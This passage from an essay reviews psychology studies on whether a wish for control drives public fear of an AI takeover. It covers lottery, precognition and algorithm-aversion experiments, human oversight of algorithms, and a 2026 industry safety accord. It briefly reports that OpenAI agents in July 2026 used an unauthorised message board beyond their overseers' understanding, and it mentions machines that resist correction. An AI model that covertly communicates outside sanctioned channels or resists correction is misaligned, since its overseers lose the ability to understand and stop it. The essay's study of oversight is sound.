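In their fourth study, Rutjens and his colleagues asked some of the 96 participants to recall an event they couldn't control and give reasons why the future is uncontrollable. This group then gave higher priority to research on stem cells and nanotechnology than the comparison group did, and was keener on hybrid cars as a way to reduce carbon emissions. Forty-three of the participants also drew lines to show how they expected technology and morality to develop. The lines could rise or fall by about 18 millimetres. For technology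 up to the year 2100, the average rise was 17.8 millimetres in the group that had thought about lacking control and 14.1 in the comparison group. For morality, the averages were 6.8 and 1.1 millimetres.

This is a problem for the control explanation. If lacking control makes people want more technology and expect more from it, the wish for control could lead them to share Kurzweil's hopes at least as easily as to fear runaway machines. His promise that people will gain power over their fates is close to what Rutjens thinks people find comforting about progress in general. Their reaction may depend on which version of the singularity they have heard. People who feel helpless might find technology reassuring if they picture it as a tool in human hands, but frightening if they picture it as a rival. The same person could want more nanotechnology and less AI. Nobody in these studies answered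 a question about AI, so the studies cannot show whether either of these happens.

The results also deserve some caution because the samples were small, several differences only just reached statistical significance, and van Elk and Lodder's finding of publication bias applies to this kind of research. In the results' favour, the combined task in the fourth study did lower people's general sense of control, from 5.26 to 4.39 out of 7. This may be because the remembered events were unpleasant, unlike a free dinner. The participants were also not just repeating ideas from the task, since listing three reasons why the future is uncontrollable would more naturally lead someone to draw a gloomy graph than a hopeful one.

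Another way to cope with a lack of control is to believe that the future is predictable. Greenaway, Louis and Hornsey (2013) tested this in *Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition*. They asked 85 Australian psychology students to write about a time when they had control or a time when they had none, then measured their belief in psychic predictions and horoscopes. Belief averaged 2.75 out of 7 among those who recalled lacking control and 2.17 among those who recalled having it, so both groups were sceptical on average.

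The researchers then reversed the experiment. They gave 53 people on a university campus a summary of either a scientific paper claiming to have found evidence of precognition or a rebuttal. Those who read that precognition exists felt more in control of their lives (5.37 compared with 4.75). In a third experiment, with 132 students, reading that precognition exists raised the sense of control only among those who had first recalled a time when they lacked control.

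This last result looks like compensation, but it has the same problem as Hoogeveen's. Among students who read about monkeys instead of precognition, recalling a lack of control made no significant difference to how much control they felt. If the task didn't lower their sense of control, it is unclear what the belief in precognition was compensating for.

Still, the idea that prediction is comforting could apply to the singularity. Vinge and Kurzweil both offered dates, and a date may make a frightening future feel more manageable. But Greenaway and colleagues argue that knowing the future comforts people because it lets them avoid what is coming. A forecast of an unstoppable machine takeover would therefore offer little comfort. People might find more in a forecast that gave them something to do, such as supporting a pause in AI development.

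### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment that lowered people's general sense of control and then measured their fear of an AI takeover. This is a serious gap because such an experiment would be the most direct test of the control explanation, which people have offered in various forms for years.

It would not be hard to test whether a lower sense of control makes people more afraid of an AI singularity. Hoogeveen and colleagues calculated for their own study that about 185 people in each of two groups would give an 80 per cent chance of strong evidence, if the effect is as large as the corrected average from earlier research. The harder part is to lower people's sense of control without mentioning machines, and to check that the method has worked. The researchers should also ask about unrelated fears, to rule out general anxiety, and about hopes for AI, because greater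 hope among people who feel less control would count against the control explanation.

For now, the experimental case for the control explanation rests on an analogy with other beliefs, and the evidence about those beliefs is shaky. That is a reason to doubt the explanation, but it doesn't refute it, because writing a hundred words about a missed train is a poor imitation of losing a job or a home. An ethics committee would rightly stop researchers from causing such a loss.

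### Changing the message

Under the evidence test, fear should respond to what people learn. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The experiments used news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, emphasised its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its possible benefits. They tested a common complaint, which Berent also makes, that talk of a machine takeover draws attention away from more pressing problems such as biased programs.

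The participants were much more concerned about AI's immediate risks than about existential ones. According to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, people remained aware of present threats even after seeing apocalyptic warnings. This agrees with the polls in which hacking and job losses came well above extinction. It also fits poorly with the idea that fear of runaway machines hides some more ordinary worry, because participants still reported the ordinary worries. Headlines are a mild treatment, though, and people who read about extinction every day for a year might react differently.

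In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans about AI before and after they read a packet of articles. The study ran between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 participants who passed a reading test. Most of the packets were neutral explanations, seven or eight pages long, of either large language models or recommendation systems. One version described the systems in human terms, saying for example that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

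The choice of language made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including concern about losing control. They measured this concern partly by asking how much participants agreed that people might be unable to switch off very advanced AI. For language models alone, the result on losing control was inconclusive.

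This is some evidence against Pinker and others who trace the fear to people's habit of imagining machines with human minds. If they were right, removing the human language should have calmed readers at least a little. But Americans in 2026 had for years been hearing about machines that think, and reading a few pages without such language may not undo that. Hou and colleagues note that repeated exposure could have an effect that one session does not show.

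A separate group of 97 people read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms of AI, one of which compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. The evidence for both changes was strong. So people do respond to what they read, and more to its content than to its style. They also respond more than national polls suggest, since general opinion in those polls hardly moved after a summer of alarming news. However, the experiment required readers to pay attention and pass a test, and few people read the news that carefully.

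It was unclear whether the frightening articles changed people's concern about losing control of AI, which is the question that matters most here. With 97 people, the study could have missed a modest change. To avoid repetition, the researchers also used different statements about control before and after the reading, and everyone saw the two sets in the same order. If the second set was easier or harder to agree with than the first, this could have hidden a real change. The question about AI's effect on society, by contrast, was the same both times.

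The study that found the clearest shift in beliefs about a takeover wasn't really an experiment. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values better than earlier systems because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

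*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports survey answers from 89 audience members before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

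| How much they knew about the topic before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this pattern if people were responding to evidence. They would learn more from an argument they had never heard than from one they had heard many times and already taken into account. The drop among self-described experts comes from only two people and may mean nothing.

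We would also expect this result if a good speaker persuaded people who had no replies ready. Kestin and Soares take people's increased confidence as a sign that they had updated their beliefs, but a persuasive bad argument also increases confidence. Confidence rose most among those who had known only a little, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which may be too much after one evening.

The audience was also far from typical. People had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and their average estimate before the talk was about three times the average that AI researchers gave in 2023. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the results exaggerate the effect. Those who stayed knew what the speaker hoped to hear, though their answers were anonymous. The speaker also helped write up the study.

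The main weakness is the lack of a control group. Some people might have raised their estimates after any hour spent thinking about AI. Nobody asked the audience how powerless they felt, and an hour of hearing that everyone will die could make people feel more helpless as well as better informed. A useful comparison would be an evening at the same place with LeCun, who is just as confident of the opposite view. If the newcomers then lowered their estimates by 12 points, the shift in March would look more like the effect of a confident speaker than of the evidence about AI.

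## Whether people want control or only the feeling of it

If people fear a superintelligence mainly because they want to feel in control, control that does nothing should calm them about as well as control that works. Nobody seems to have tested this. The nearest evidence comes from studies of lotteries, patients with panic disorder, and people deciding whether to rely on a computer's forecasts.

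### Langer's lottery

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success higher than the real odds justify. In her best-known experiment, she sold office workers lottery tickets for a dollar each, in the form of cards picturing football players. Twenty-seven people chose their own card, and 26 others were given one. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. On average, people who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 and the others asked for $1.96, though choosing a card did not improve its chances of winning.

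*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes another of Langer's lotteries, in which some people learned the three numbers on their ticket over several days and others learned them all at once. Everyone could then swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who learned their numbers gradually, 64 per cent kept their original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

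Other psychologists have had trouble repeating these results. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, quotes Anton Kühberger and three colleagues, who reported four failed attempts in 1995. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In one, some people picked three numbers from one to six and others received three at random. On a scale from 1 to 9, the pickers rated their chance of winning at an average of 5.49, and the others at 5.45.

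Klusowski and colleagues suggest that Langer's office workers may have wanted more money for their tickets because they liked the player they had picked, or because they would have regretted selling a winning ticket. In a few of the later experiments, some people did think their own choice was more likely to win, but they had chosen it because they already believed it was luckier. Clark and Wohl reply that this leaves plenty of room for illusions, since many lottery players pick family birthdays because they think those numbers are special. Still, a trivial choice evidently doesn't make most people feel in charge, so token control may often fail to produce even a sense of control.

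The panic experiment, which Clark and Wohl also describe, is closer to the subject because it involved real fear. Patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can make them very anxious. The experimenters gave some of them a dial and said it could lower the amount of gas. The dial did nothing, but the patients who had it felt less anxious and had milder panic symptoms. They thought the dial worked, so this result fits both explanations.

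### Two percentiles of control

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to study people who know how little control they have. A series of forecasting experiments comes close to doing this.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people quickly lose confidence in a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than a human forecaster. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by the same researchers, tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could alter its forecasts.

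Participants had to forecast how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They gave the ranks in percentiles, so a student at the 70th percentile had done better than 70 per cent of the others. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus. A statistical model could do the job for them, but the researchers told everyone that it missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, most participants had to choose between relying on the model and relying on their own judgement. The groups differed in how far they could alter the model's forecasts if they chose it. (One group in the first experiment could use the model as freely as they liked, so they had no choice to make.)

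| Experiment | What people could change | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| First, in a laboratory | Nothing | 32% |
| First, in a laboratory | Half of the forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| First, in a laboratory | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Second, online | Nothing | 47% |
| Second, online | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Second, online | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
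| Second, online | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

An adjustment of two percentiles is small compared with the model's average error of 17.5. The online participants could earn up to 50 cents, and lost ten cents for every five percentiles of average error beyond the first five. Moving every forecast two percentiles in the right direction could earn them at most ten cents more. They knew about the limit, because they had to type out a sentence describing it. Those who chose the model changed its forecasts by less than they were allowed to, moving them by five percentiles on average when the limit was ten and by 1.3 when it was two.

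Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result, but not necessarily more of it. This is probably the best evidence that people value control without paying much attention to what it achieves, but it applies to a minority. In the online experiment, 47 per cent accepted the model with no say in its forecasts, and 32 per cent refused it even when they could move the forecasts by two percentiles. If the option to adjust forecasts put nobody off, it changed the decision of the remaining fifth. With about 200 people in each group, the real difference in acceptance between a limit of ten percentiles and a limit of two could be as large as 12 percentage points, so people may care somewhat about how much control they have.

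A small amount of control is also different from control that has no effect. Adjusting a forecast by two percentiles has some effect, however small, whereas pressing the close-door button in most American lifts changes nothing. The closest equivalent to that button was in the groups that could not alter the model, where people who chose the model still entered their own forecasts, which did not affect their pay. But they had already made their choice by then, and nobody measured whether entering the forecasts comforted them.

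People also wanted a say over forecasts made by other people. In a further experiment with about 2,000 people, letting participants adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who relied on an algorithm from 46 to 69 per cent. It raised the share who relied on another person's forecasts by almost as much, from 21 to 41 per cent.

Having a little control can make people more willing to give up the rest. In the third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts by a method the researchers assigned, then chose a method for ten more. Thirty per cent of those who had been free to adjust the model chose to use it unadjusted, compared with 12 per cent of those who had been given no say in the forecasts. Part of this difference may arise because people given no say had made no forecasts of their own, so they hadn't learned how inaccurate theirs would be. Trusting the model was sensible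 here, since people who relied on it alone missed by 18.2 percentiles in the second round and people who relied on themselves missed by 24.5. But the gradual dependence that Samuel Butler described would consist of many decisions like this one, and some could involve less trustworthy machines.

### Later studies, and how far they reach

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only partly reproduced the earlier results. They also let people influence the model's design. People were more willing to use the model when they could choose the type of algorithm, but not when they could choose which facts it used.

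The effect was clearer in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), in which 280 people were asked to predict how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. When people could not change the model's predictions, 51.1 per cent chose to rely on it. When they could move each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9 per cent did. Charts showing how the model worked made little difference. The share relying on the model was 63.9 per cent with them and 60.2 per cent without, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

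This supports the finding that people want a say, but not the finding that how much say they get hardly matters. The model's predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average, so an adjustment of 50 could correct a large part of a typical error. Some participants also made good use of the model's predictions. Of the 68 who outperformed the model, 67 had access to them.

All these experiments used fairly simple statistical models. A limited search found no similar experiment with a current chatbot or an AI agent that acts on its own.

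Deciding whether to use such a model is very different from fearing an AI takeover. The participants knew how large the model's errors usually were, could decline to use it and had only a few dollars at stake. Nobody knows how often a superintelligence would go wrong, and people could not opt out of living in a world with one. People may also be reluctant to use a model because they enjoy forecasting or think they are good at it, rather than because they fear the model. People fear that a runaway machine would resist correction, which the forecasting model never does. Being allowed to make small adjustments helps with ordinary errors, but it wouldn't help with a system that ignored the adjustments. People who don't check carefully how much control they have when ten cents are at stake may well do so when they think their lives are at stake.

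### What a person in charge needs

Diplomats and campaigners have spent more than a decade discussing what real control over a machine requires, mostly in talks about autonomous weapons. They often call it "meaningful human control", but disagree about the exact definition. Under a reasonable version, the person in charge must know what the system is doing, have the authority to overrule it, have enough time to decide, and have a working way to stop it. Lacking one of these can make the others useless. In July 2026 OpenAI had the authority and the means to stop its agents, but didn't understand what they were doing.

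Governments often promise that an official will check the decisions of an algorithm, such as a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. They all rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green concluded from the evidence that people cannot do what these policies require. He also argued that the policies create a false sense of security, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the official who is supposed to catch its errors. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he wants it to produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

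People who oversee algorithms often have too little time. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that the people who oversee automated decisions about Gmail accounts are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. He added that people may not be good at such decisions anyway. A reviewer with 240 cases in an eight-hour day, for example, would have two minutes for each, including those where the algorithm is wrong.

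People in this position may also take the blame when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and how the media reported them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as explained by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. In *This morning's Observer column*, John Naughton applies the term to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver of a self-driving Uber.

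A self-driving Uber hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had a steering wheel, a brake and full authority to use them, but the car's software alerted her only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The driver was partly to blame, since investigators found she had been looking at her phone. But it is very hard to watch a self-driving car closely for hours, and Uber had designed the job that required it. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

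In such cases, token control has little to do with comfort. The operator may know that she can't do what her employer expects, and the company benefits from having someone else to blame.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it as voluntary and says it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording of each of the accord's four layers.

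| Who acts | What the companies promised | What these people could change or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who run the models | Monitor what models can do, and make sure they don't hack other systems | They could stop a model, as they already could |
| An internal team | Check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems | They could get faults fixed if managers support them |
| An external auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the monitoring works | Nothing directly |
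| An independent committee of the board | Receive reports and make sure someone fixes the problems | They could press for a halt, and the full board could order one, as it already could |

None of the accord's four layers mentions a new power to halt training or withdraw a model. But the accord offers more than a feeling of control, because it should bring information to people who already have authority, and a lack of understanding was a large part of the problem in July. If a board committee had learned in June that OpenAI's agents were using an unauthorised message board, it might have insisted on stopping the tests. The power of such committees will vary. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

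The auditor's position is weaker. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. An audit's force also depends on what must happen after a bad result. A financial auditor can't close a company, but if one refuses to approve the accounts, lenders may demand repayment and a stock exchange may suspend the shares. The accord gives AI auditors no such backing. METR could publicly criticise part of Anthropic's risk report, but it could not make the company do anything. When outside investigators examined the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI chose the period they looked at.

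The accord gives people outside the companies very little effective control. It might still calm them if they want only a sense of control. Compensatory control theory would predict that people who feel powerless take comfort when a president and six powerful companies promise order. Zuckerberg wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" that the technology will work as intended.

It is unclear whether the accord calmed anyone. Most Americans in the AP-NORC poll, which ended the day before the signing, wanted the government to keep AI under human control. The accord instead leaves this to companies whose leaders most Americans say they don't trust. ABC News' October poll came after the signing, but there are no matching figures from September to compare it with. A good test would be to ask people the same question before and after such an announcement, and also what they think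 it allows anyone to stop. If the people who felt calmer knew that it allowed no one to stop anything new, that would strongly support the control explanation.

### Wanting a say

People who accept token control, like the patients with the dial, often can't tell it from real control. They may still care whether anyone can stop a dangerous machine, and not only about feeling that someone can. Few people can check an AI company's safeguards, just as few airline passengers can inspect an engine.

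Wanting a small amount of control isn't necessarily irrational either. A single vote almost never decides an election, yet most people would be angry if the government took theirs away. They would also be angry to learn that nobody had counted it, even if the result was the same. They care that their share in the decision is real, even though it is tiny. Some of the people who wanted to move a forecast by two percentiles may likewise have wanted a real share in determining their bonus.

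A demand for control can be legitimate even when the danger is small. Residents may reasonably want a say over a data centre that would harm nobody. Someone who thinks a machine takeover is impossible may still object to a few companies deciding which jobs AI will replace. The AI experts in Pew's survey were about as likely as the public to want more control over AI in their own lives, though far fewer of them were worried about AI. Wanting control is therefore poor evidence that a person is afraid, let alone that the wish for control caused the fear.

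But meeting the political demand would not remove the danger. A parliament with full legal authority over an AI company might still be unable to stop a model that the company itself couldn't stop. A company could also control its models perfectly while the public had no control over the company. People who say that AI is "out of control" may mean either problem, and pollsters rarely ask which one they mean.
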